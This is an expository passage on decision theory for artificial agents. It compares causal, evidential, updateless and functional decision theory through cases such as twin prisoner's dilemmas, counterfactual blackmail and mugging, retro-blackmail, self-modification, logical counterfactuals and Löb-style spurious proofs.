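The agents are deterministic and identical, each knows this, and they can't communicate. In the causal graph, neither action influences the other, so an agent using CDT assigns the other agent some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more for every value of p, so the agent defects. The other agent makes the same calculation and also defects, so they get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

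The calculation averages over four cells of the table, though two of them describe identical programs giving different outputs, which can't happen. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT ignores the logical connection between the programs' outputs because it isn't causal. An agent using EDT compares only the two possible results, 2 and 1, and cooperates.

The agents don't have to be perfect copies. If the other agent matches the first one's choice 90% of the time, whether the first cooperates or defects, an EDT agent values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An EDT agent cooperates whenever the chance of a match is above 75%, while a CDT agent still defects.

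Soares and Fallenstein also describe a situation in which CDT's answer is correct. If an engineer can rewrite one agent after the copy exists but before either has acted, the engineer should make that agent defect, since the other will stay the same. But an engineer writing the program that both agents will run should make it cooperate. Under CDT both agents defect, which is the right choice only for the first engineer.

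### The case for defecting and taking both boxes

Many decision theorists don't regard any of this as a failure. They hold that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy for the same reason that it is rational to take both boxes. When the agent chooses, the million is already either in the box or not. Someone who could see inside and wanted the agent to be as rich as possible would tell it to take both boxes, whatever they saw. The agent can't consult such a person, but it already knows what the advice would be. Similarly, the copy in the next room will either cooperate or defect. The agent gets 1 more by defecting in either case, and the resemblance between the two programs doesn't give either one influence over the other.

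The evidentialist asks why, in that case, the agents that take one box are so much richer. Isaacs and Levinstein give the causal theorist's reply that this compares the wrong groups, since agents should be compared with others whose room held the same amount of money. Whether the room holds $1,000 or $1,001,000, agents that take both boxes leave with all of it, and agents that take one box leave with $1,000 less. Agents that take one box are richer overall because the predictor tends to send them into rooms with more money. A predictor could also give a million dollars to everyone who always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide.

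Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how an agent reaches its decision, alphabetically or otherwise, and responds only to which boxes it expects the agent to take. They also deny that "whatever is in the box, you get $1,000 more" is independent support for CDT. To imagine the action changing while the contents stay the same is already to suppose an action in CDT's way. EDT has its own version of the comparison, in which the contents vary with the action and taking one box comes out better. This second reply seems right, and it means that the argument can't settle the matter for anyone who doubts CDT's counterfactuals. It doesn't show that those counterfactuals are wrong, however. (Whether an agent's wealth is a fair test of its decision theory is a separate dispute.)

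In the most recent defence of CDT, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) tries to make the theory's counterfactuals look natural by describing a Newcomb's problem that could really take place. A facility examines each participant and predicts their choice from statistical patterns, perhaps using their age or grades. Such a predictor would be far from perfect but could be accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. Neal thinks that once people picture the setup in this much detail, they will see that they should take both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not change their grades. Likewise, he thinks the players should defect in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

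Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would be possible only if the predictor simulated the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would then be conscious too, on the view that consciousness depends only on how a mind functions. While deciding, a participant couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. With these prizes, even CDT therefore recommends taking one box, as long as the chance of being the simulation is above about 0.1% and the simulated participant cares how much money the real one gets.

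This is an ingenious way to get the popular answer from CDT, and it makes the 99% cases much less of a problem for the theory. However, Neal poses the standard problem for human participants and calls the simulation fantastic. For an artificial agent, simulation may be routine because, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, other agents can duplicate or inspect its source code. Neal's argument also doesn't apply to the dilemma against a copy. The agent may not know which copy it is, but neither copy's choice causes the other's, so an agent following CDT defects either way.

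CDT defects against the copy and refuses the blackmailer for the same reason. It holds fixed everything that the action doesn't cause, which includes the scandal, the lesion and the coin as well as the prediction and the copy's choice. EDT holds nothing fixed that the action is evidence about, so it cooperates with the copy but also pays the blackmailer. Anyone who wants to cooperate with the copy and refuse the blackmailer has to explain why the copy's choice should vary with the agent's own while the scandal stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the difference is whether something depends on the agent's decision procedure. A copy runs the same procedure and a good predictor models it, but whether the scandal happened doesn't depend on what the procedure returns.

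## Judging single acts or whole policies

The agents compared so far disagreed about what would follow from an action, but each ranked its actions after taking all its observations into account. A formal definition can instead rank whole policies before the agent observes anything, and then select the action that the best policy assigns to what the agent observes.

For the walker with the umbrella, choosing an act after hearing the forecast and choosing among the four policies beforehand give the same answer. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. After a forecast of sun, the probability of rain is about 27%, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 7.3 and taking it is worth 5. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is about 86%, and leaving the umbrella is worth only 1.4. By either method, the walker should take the umbrella only after a forecast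 of rain.

| Policy | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 |
| Never take it | 4 |
| Take it only after a forecast of rain | 6 |
| Take it only after a forecast of sun | 3 |

The two methods agree because the value of a policy π splits into one term for each observation x:

EU(π) = Σ P(x) EU(π(x) | x).

Here P(x) is the probability of observation x, and EU(π(x) | x) is the expected utility, given x, of the action the policy assigns to it. Picking the best action for each observation separately maximizes each term, and therefore the sum. But this works only if the policy doesn't affect P(x) and the payoff after one observation doesn't depend on what the policy assigns to another. The walker's plans for the umbrella don't affect the weather forecast, but a predictor may respond to the agent's policy.

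### A blackmailer who reads the code

The two methods give different answers in a case that Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail. An artificial agent has again grown rich on the stock market, and an honest researcher has its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that day. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only after becoming quite sure that the agent would pay.

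Suppose the agent finds the virus in place. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a CDT agent pays. It refused to pay over the scandal because paying couldn't change whether there was one, but this payment stops the virus. An EDT agent also pays, because once the virus is there, paying is associated with the smaller loss.

Before the researcher has acted, refusing is the better policy, even though paying is the better act for an agent that has found the virus. If the agent's policy is to pay, the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher foresees that too and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

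Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. Suppose the researcher misjudges payers and refusers equally often, with probability e, and releases the virus whenever they predict that the agent will pay. If the virus costs exactly $150 million, a paying agent loses $100(1 − e) million on average and a refusing agent loses $150e million. Refusing is better as long as the researcher is wrong less than 40% of the time.

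### Paying after the coin has landed

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that refuses blackmail never has to act on its policy, because the virus never arrives. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a thought experiment from the discussion site LessWrong, following the better policy does cost the agent money. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

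Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. Omega doesn't need to be very accurate for the policies to rank this way. If it is right equally often about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay Omega, though they would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them before the coin toss. An agent asked that early could bind itself, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it didn't pay. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn about the game only after the coin has landed.

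Ranking policies instead of acts doesn't by itself make an agent pay. An agent that ranks policies using everything it now knows, including that the coin landed tails, would give heads a probability of zero and value a policy of paying at −$100. It gets the $4,950 figure only if it uses the probabilities it would have had before the toss. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between researchers, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that separates agents that use their observations when they rank policies from agents that ignore them. Abram Demski answered with counterfactual mugging.

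### How policy selection works

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the procedure as a formula. The agent considers every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs, and for each one it calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

The sum runs over possible histories E of the world. U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to that history if it implements f. In the mugging, if the agent implements the mapping under which it pays, it has a 0.5 probability of losing $100 and a 0.5 probability of gaining $10,000. The agent selects the mapping f\* with the highest total. When it receives an input X, it returns f\*(X). Calculating f\* doesn't require X, so an agent that remembers f\* never has to calculate another expected utility.

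The number of possible mappings from observations to actions grows quickly. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are more than a million. This would be a serious problem for a program that had to compare them all, but a definition only has to specify what makes one mapping better than another.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing among whole policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied it in 2004 to a problem with infinitely many decisions. In such problems, every step can look worthwhile on its own even though the whole sequence turns out badly. Wei Dai later used the idea in a proposal for artificial agents.

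Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers an agent that is a program S, which receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and must choose an output. The agent represents the world as another program that runs S within it, and looks for the output that would make the world-program run best by the agent's preferences. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent doesn't revise its probabilities after an observation.

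An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one by one without replacing them. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The best policy assigns an answer to each sequence of draws: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two, and so on. Ordinary updating gives the same answers.

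Dai's first version chose an output only for the input the agent had received. This can fail when copies of an agent receive different inputs. Suppose two copies are in rooms 1 and 2, and they earn money only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own output can't decide which copy should press which button. A mapping from inputs to outputs can assign the left button to room 1 and the right button to room 2. McAllister's formula ranks whole mappings, and McAllister cites a later post in which Dai corrected the fault.

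### Leaving the repair to the agent

CDT agents can see in advance that they would do better by refusing blackmail, so one might expect a capable agent to rewrite its own decision rule without its programmers having to do it. Soares and Fallenstein test this suggestion with a CDT agent that will play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs as before. At time 1, the agent can rewrite itself. At time 2, somebody copies it. At time 3, each copy can rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play.

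At time 1, the agent has not yet been copied, so a rewrite would affect both players. If the agent leaves itself unchanged, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it makes itself cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. If the agent has not rewritten itself by time 3, CDT recommends against doing so. CDT now treats the other copy's choice as fixed, and becoming a cooperator would lower the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other copy did.

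Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal in terms of the agent's "optimization target", which combines its preferences with a method for constructing counterfactuals. At time 1, the agent evaluates actions by their effects from time 1 onward, but by time 3 it considers only their effects from time 3 onward. Its target has changed, although on their account its preferences haven't.

It is debatable whether the preferences stay the same in this example. After the copying, "money for me" refers to a different bank account for each copy. If each cared equally about both accounts, cooperating would raise the total by 1 whatever the other copy did, and a CDT agent would cooperate at time 3 too. Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists preferences that refer to the agent itself among unsolved problems. Blackmail doesn't raise this difficulty, because only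 one agent has money to lose.

At time 1, CDT recommends preventing the target from moving again. To do this, the agent should rewrite itself to always do what would have been best according to the causal effects as they stood at the rewrite. The new agent does well in any Newcomb-like problem that begins after the rewrite, but still does badly in problems that began earlier, such as one where a predictor already had the old code.

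### Predictions from the original code

Soares and Fallenstein's retro-blackmail case exploits this weakness. The virus and the payment are the same as before, but the researcher now works from the agent's original source code. After the researcher obtains the code but before they decide whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay. The researcher knows this and has to predict from the original code whether the agent will rewrite itself.

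The table shows the agent's losses.

| | Researcher expects the rewrite | Researcher expects no rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rewrites itself to refuse | $0 | $150m |
| Agent leaves itself alone | $0 | $100m |

The rewrite can't causally affect a forecast that the researcher makes from the old code, so a CDT agent compares the two rows within each column. The rewrite makes no difference in the first column and costs an extra $50 million in the second, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself. The researcher can follow this reasoning too, and therefore releases the virus and collects $100 million.

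A CDT agent that is certain of being blackmailed would even pay to avoid the improvement. It would expect that, once improved, it would refuse the researcher and lose an extra $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to stop the installation. An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help, because the original code already exists when the agent starts running.

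Policy selection doesn't solve this problem if the agent keeps CDT's counterfactuals. According to Soares and Fallenstein, such an agent refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in the retro-blackmail case. To refuse in that case, it also needs a logical counterfactual, in which the researcher's model of the old code gives the same output as the agent. They add that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

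*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) argues that people have little reason to worry about old predictions, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough to matter. This seems right for people, but somebody may well have kept a copy of an artificial agent's first version.

The programmers, like the engineer who writes the program for both copies, are in a better position than the agent. Even by CDT's standard, they should write a program that refuses, so they need to know which policies are good before they start.

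### Giving up a sure gain

A defender of CDT can accept that programmers should build an agent that refuses and still deny that refusing is the best available action once the virus is in place. When the agent refuses, it knowingly picks the more expensive action.

Schwarz takes this position in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both, and Schwarz thinks this is the rational choice. He thinks being irrational is an advantage both in this problem and in cases of blackmail.

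Parfit's hitchhiker, another case in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, makes the sure gain look less attractive. A near-perfect predictor finds a traveller dying in the desert and will drive them to the city only if it predicts that they will pay $1,000 on arrival. The traveller could keep the money without penalty after arriving. But because the predictor is so accurate, almost nobody who would keep the money reaches the city, so the payment looks like a pure loss only if we ignore how the traveller got there.

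This defence works less well when the policy harms the agent that follows it. The same post adapts a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which an agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a real bomb, and taking it will burn the agent to death. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that an agent who saw the bomb would take the right-hand box. If it had predicted left, it would have put nothing in the left-hand box. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

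Before the predictor acts, a policy of going left even on seeing a bomb carries a one in 10^24 chance of burning to death, while a policy of going right almost certainly means hours of cleaning up glitter. Going left is the better policy unless burning to death is about 10^24 times as bad as the cleaning. An agent that chooses the best policy will therefore go left even when it sees a live bomb there, and set it off.

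*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a way to make this more acceptable. Everyone agrees that an agent should commit in advance to refusing blackmail if it can. It could also make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The post suggests letting decision theory address which choices are rational, and studying these commitments under another name. An agent that made the general commitment would still go left, but it would be honoring its earlier commitment, and nobody would have to call the choice rational.

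The new name may help philosophers stop talking past one another, but someone writing a formal definition still has to choose what it returns. If it returns the best act given the facts, an agent using a heuristic that approximates it well will pay blackmailers, so the programmers won't want that heuristic. If it returns the action that the best policy assigns, it will sometimes return an action that any well-informed friend would advise against. Soares and Fallenstein choose policies. That seems the better choice for people deciding what to build, and the bomb case is weak evidence against it, because an agent that really saw the bomb would have much better reason to think it had misunderstood the predictor than to think it had met a one in 10^24 error.

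### Which prior, and what it should contain

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for policy selection. The available policies include one that responds to every observation exactly as a CDT agent would, so an agent that picks the best available policy can't expect to do worse than the CDT agent. But this expectation depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. The argument therefore gives no guarantee to an agent with a bad prior, and it includes no rule for choosing one.

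*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post, examines the source of the 0.5 probabilities in Nesov's calculation. His agent learns the rules of the game and the result of the toss at the same time, from Omega's announcement, so it never knew the rules while still giving heads a probability of 0.5. To justify paying, someone has to construct a state of belief that includes the rules but not the result.

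The prior also has to cover predictors that the agent never meets. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so refusing is better if p exceeds about 33%. Other readers replied that No-mega becomes very unlikely once Omega has appeared. Their reply is reasonable, but it uses the observation that Omega has appeared, while the case for paying depends on ignoring the observation that the coin landed tails.

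Evidence can't always make up for a bad prior. In the urn example, an agent that started with a wrong estimate of the proportion of red balls could still do better as it saw more draws, because the best policy assigns different answers to different draws. In the mugging, the agent pays $100 for a possibility that the evidence has already ruled out. It should pay if its prior probability of heads was above about 1%, and nothing it observes afterwards can change that prior probability.

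In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski calls the choice of prior a basic problem with UDT. He also asks whether realistic embedded agents have a prior, or only a series of partly coherent beliefs. He had sometimes thought that the updateless approach was doomed and that another theory would have to explain why an agent should pay Omega. Dai wrote in 2023 that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track.

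The choice is even harder when it depends on a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega uses the billionth decimal digit of π in place of the coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even it pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so it doesn't let someone who hasn't calculated the digit treat it as a fair coin. If the digit is odd, a policy of paying is therefore worth −$100. Justifying payment in that case requires a prior that leaves out the digit but includes enough mathematics to work out what each policy would earn.

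It is unclear how to separate the two. Leaving the digit out of the prior seems arbitrary for an agent that could calculate it in a second. Dai's original proposal relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply probabilities for mathematical claims, and he calls handling such uncertainty an open problem.

A prior that includes all mathematical truths does not work for a deterministic agent. The output of the agent's own program is one of those truths, so the agent would run into EDT's problem with zero-probability options.

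## Supposing that one's own program gives a different output

A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, as fixed as the sum of two numbers. An agent deciding whether to cooperate with its copy still has to ask what would happen if its program returned a different output, and so does an agent facing a blackmailer who works from the agent's original code. The answer is a logical counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if a fixed program gave an output it does not give.

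### One computation in two places

Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain what connects an agent with its copy. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Even if they had no shared history, with one built by humans and the other by aliens, they would still show the same result because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between each calculator's output and that function subjunctive dependence.

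Subjunctive dependence includes ordinary causation. A scribe who copies down the result from a calculator in Paris would write something else if the result were different. But subjunctive dependence excludes coincidences. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) supposes that the output of its decision function changes, along with whatever depends on that output, and holds everything else fixed. It therefore cooperates with its copy and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but sees no reason to give up smoking.

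However, if the function returns "defect" for some input, there is no possible world in which it returns "cooperate" for that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 equals 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from an impossible supposition like this, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

They consider avoiding the contradiction by asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the agent's real function. For the forecast to match the imagined choice, the agent would also have to suppose that its real function behaves like the other one wherever somebody models it, which is again impossible.

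In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility, and can't see why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use it. The suggestion is reasonable when the prediction comes from the agent's own code. If the programmers had written different code, a researcher who stole it to predict the agent's choice would have made a different prediction, and this scenario is possible. But the suggestion doesn't help when another team has independently written an equivalent program, because different code in this agent would have left that program unchanged. A definition on which an agent's choice determines what independent copies do therefore needs the impossible supposition that the same program gives a different output.

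### What follows from an impossibility

On the standard account of counterfactuals, developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if the walker had left the umbrella at home, the walker would have got wet" is true when the walker gets wet in the relevant possible worlds where the umbrella stays at home. An impossible supposition holds in no possible world, so no world can make the conditional false, and every counterfactual with such a supposition is true on this account.

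Such counterfactuals are useless for choosing between actions. Suppose that the program in the five-and-ten problem returns 5. Then "if it returned 10, the universe would return 10" is true, but so is "if it returned 10, the universe would return 0". The agent can't use these statements to work out what the ten-dollar bill is worth.

Timothy Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* defends the standard account against apparent counterexamples. One concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared" sounds false, since the children could not have known and had worse things to worry about, but the standard account counts it as true because squaring the circle is impossible.

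Williamson's best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction. Let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician can say that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime would divide it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both statements, and the proof needs both. If we evaluated them by imagining an impossible world that is otherwise as normal as possible, we would have to stop before reaching the contradiction and could not complete the proof.

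Williamson explains the Hobbes example as a mistake that comes from a generally good habit. People judge a conditional by imagining that the first part is true and asking whether they would then accept the second. Here they imagine Hobbes doing ordinary geometry and don't consider that the feat is impossible. Williamson compares the result to "every golden mountain is a valley", which also sounds false but is true because there are no golden mountains to be exceptions.

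Williamson's opponents add impossible worlds to the possible ones. In the version by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, an impossible world is a set of sentences, and one is closer to ours than another if it contradicts fewer of the relevant background facts. Williamson objects that counting sentences is unlikely to give a useful ranking when the sets are infinite. He also finds it implausible that "if" should work one way for possible suppositions and very differently for impossible ones.

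He may well be right about English, but a decision theory doesn't have to use the English "if". Yudkowsky and Soares think of an agent's hypotheticals as notes on scratch paper, which help it compare actions and needn't describe any possible world. Proofs by contradiction still create a problem for such notes. From the supposition that its program cooperates, the agent should deduce that its copy cooperates too, but it must not deduce that 0 = 1, which also follows if the program in fact defects. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic such a supposition violates and how the violation affects other statements, but they are not sure that these questions are meaningful.

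Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. Supposing something should give it a probability of 1, but the probability axioms give every contradiction a probability of 0, and Williamson thinks abandoning the axioms for this purpose would be a serious mistake. Schwarz makes a related complaint about FDT. If an agent supposes a false output but remains certain of basic arithmetic, it is certain of premises that rule the supposition out, so its degrees of belief are no longer probabilities in the classical sense. Schwarz therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved for CDT.

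Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent needs to answer only a narrow kind of question, such as how a particular forecast would change. The example is encouraging for agents with limited knowledge, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. A formal definition, however, starts from a complete description of the agent, which already determines the output.

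### One node for the algorithm

One way to control what follows from the supposition is to draw its consequences in advance. We can take CDT's graph of causes and effects, add a node for the agent's algorithm, and draw arrows from it to everything that runs or models the algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein describe the calculation for updateless decision theory (UDT). For each policy π, set the node to π, recalculate whatever lies downstream, and record the expected utility:

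EU(π) = Σ P(o | do(A() = π)) u(o).

Here A() is the output of the agent's algorithm. In the copy dilemma, both players' actions lie downstream of the node, so the agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. It never reaches a contradiction, because it considers only the consequences in the graph.

This method requires someone to draw the graph correctly, which means finding every instance of an algorithm, whereas CDT requires finding only one action among the transistors. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the method would still recognise the opponent's program if it were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Comparing the text of the two programs would miss such cases. A better test is whether they give the same output for every input, but no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs.

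Imperfect copies are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph they want has arrows to the opponent's action from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent cooperates. This graph is fairly easy to draw because the description of the opponent refers to the agent.

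Suppose instead we know only that another program has agreed with the agent in 98% of past games. It may be running the agent's algorithm on unreliable hardware, in which case cooperating is worth 1.96 and defecting is worth 1.04. Or it may be an unrelated program whose choices have happened to match, like the colours of the two calculators. Then its choice doesn't depend on the agent's, and defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the other program does. The 98% figure is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide whether to draw the arrow. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over similar programs should drop off sharply as the logical correlation between them weakens, but they don't know how this would work.

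It is also unclear how much the node should cover. Suppose FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes FDT recommends A in the first problem may still assume that it recommends B′ in the second. If not, the agent could choose an act because of the advantages of some other act in another kind of problem.

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that not existing is worth 0, a miserable life 8 and a childless life 10. Let q be the probability that the father followed FDT, and suppose that otherwise the father would have had a son. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would exist with probability 1 − q,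 so that recommendation is worth 10(1 − q). If FDT recommended having children, he would certainly exist but be miserable, so that recommendation is worth 8. FDT therefore recommends having children if q is above 20%. But the man already exists, so having children would only make his life worse.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the story leads to an endless line of ancestors. If the father had a son for this reason, his own father must have been in the same position, and so on. An ancestor without such a father would have had no reason to have children, so a family that followed FDT perfectly could never exist. Schwarz answered that he hadn't assumed perfection in any of his cases, and that he sees no sense, even a statistical one, in which FDT agents do better in this case.

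His answer seems right, since the man only needs to suspect that his father followed FDT. A supporter of FDT could still compare the man to the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, who pays the driver because travellers who wouldn't pay are left in the desert. But the driver predicted what the traveller would do, whereas the father made no prediction about his son. Father and son are connected only in that both may have used the same theory to decide, and it is much less obvious that this should affect the son's choice.

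Another reader defended FDT's refusal to pay a blackmailer. The reader argued that someone who receives a threat may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast, and that their decision to pay or refuse determines whether they are real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that doesn't need a graph. It treats the whole environment, including the agent, as a program E() that returns an outcome. The agent's algorithm A() returns a policy. UDT searches for a proof of what a policy leads to, using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If E() contains a copy of A() in another programming language, a proof can account for the copy without anyone having to find it first.

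The procedure starts with the code of both programs, a list of outcomes from best to worst, and a list of policies. It then works as follows:

1. Take the best outcome, o.
2. Take the first policy, π, and check whether there is a proof that if A() = π, then E() = o. If there is, return π and stop.
3. If there is no proof, try the next policy, and continue to the end of the list.
4. If no policy works, take the next-best outcome and go through the policies again.
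5. If there is no proof for any outcome, return the alphabetically first policy.

In the copy dilemma, the procedure first tries a payoff of 3, which goes only to an agent that defects while the other cooperates. Since E() runs the same program for both players, neither policy implies this outcome. The procedure then tries 2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate". It also refuses to pay in the retro-blackmail case, because it can prove that agents that refuse never receive the virus.

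No computer could run the procedure in full, because that requires determining when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein consider this acceptable in a definition. A more serious limitation is that the procedure needs a proof of a definite outcome, so it has trouble with environments that involve chance. Proofs may also be unavailable when other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

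The procedure also fails in a very simple case. An example is again the program that always returns "Low", in an environment where "High" has a payoff of 3 and "Med" has a payoff of 2. Peano arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return "Med". In classical logic, a false statement implies every statement, so Peano arithmetic also proves that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. If "Med" comes before "High" in the list of policies, the procedure returns "Med" as the best policy, even though returning "Med" would give a payoff of only 2.

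Soares and Fallenstein report a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showing that the procedure avoids this mistake when A() is the procedure itself. Suppose it found a proof that it never returns "Med". It could then prove that returning "Med" leads to the best outcome, so it would return "Med", contradicting the first proof. As long as Peano arithmetic is consistent, the procedure therefore can't find such a proof, and it picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. This is enough for an agent that uses the procedure to make its own decisions, but not for a definition that should return the best available action for any agent we describe to it.

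### How a proof can make an agent take less money

A slightly different proof search can still fail, even when the agent reasons about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent gets whatever number it returns. Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for a proof of two statements together: "if the agent returns 5, it gets x" and "if the agent returns 10, it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and returns 5, though one would expect it never to find one.

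The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable",

□(□P → P) → □P.

According to Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a particular statement P only if it can already prove P. This is surprising because the conditional looks like harmless trust in one's own proofs.

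Let P be the statement "if the agent returns 5, it gets 5, and if it returns 10, it gets 0". Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and returns 5, since 5 is greater than 0. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't return 10, and a false statement implies anything. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five-dollar bill.

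Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten-dollar bill because of a proof that it would get nothing for taking it, and the proof works only because the agent rejects the bill. Thinking for longer doesn't help. UDT's search avoids this problem because a false implication would make UDT choose the action it had supposedly ruled out, which would contradict the proof. Here, the false implication makes the agent avoid the action, so the proof remains valid.

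An agent can also make the opposite mistake. *5-and-10*, a LessWrong wiki entry last edited in March 2026, describes an agent that reasons it will never take the five-dollar bill. It concludes that taking the bill would lead to any payoff at all, and so it takes the bill. Whether an algorithm makes either mistake depends on what it can deduce about itself.

An agent could instead look for the shortest proof of what each action leads to. This works in the simple universe, because it is easy to prove that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10. But spurious proofs can also be short. If we replace the universe with a complicated program that provably does the same thing, a genuine proof has to work through the complications, while a spurious one can bypass them. Adding uncertainty about the situation doesn't reliably help. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the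 usual mistake when reasoning about that 95%.

### Troll Bridge

A common precaution is the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action that it proves it won't take. If its logic is consistent, it can never prove that it won't take any given action, so it can't find the spurious proofs that depend on such a proof. *Troll Bridge*, a LessWrong post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a problem for agents that use this rule.

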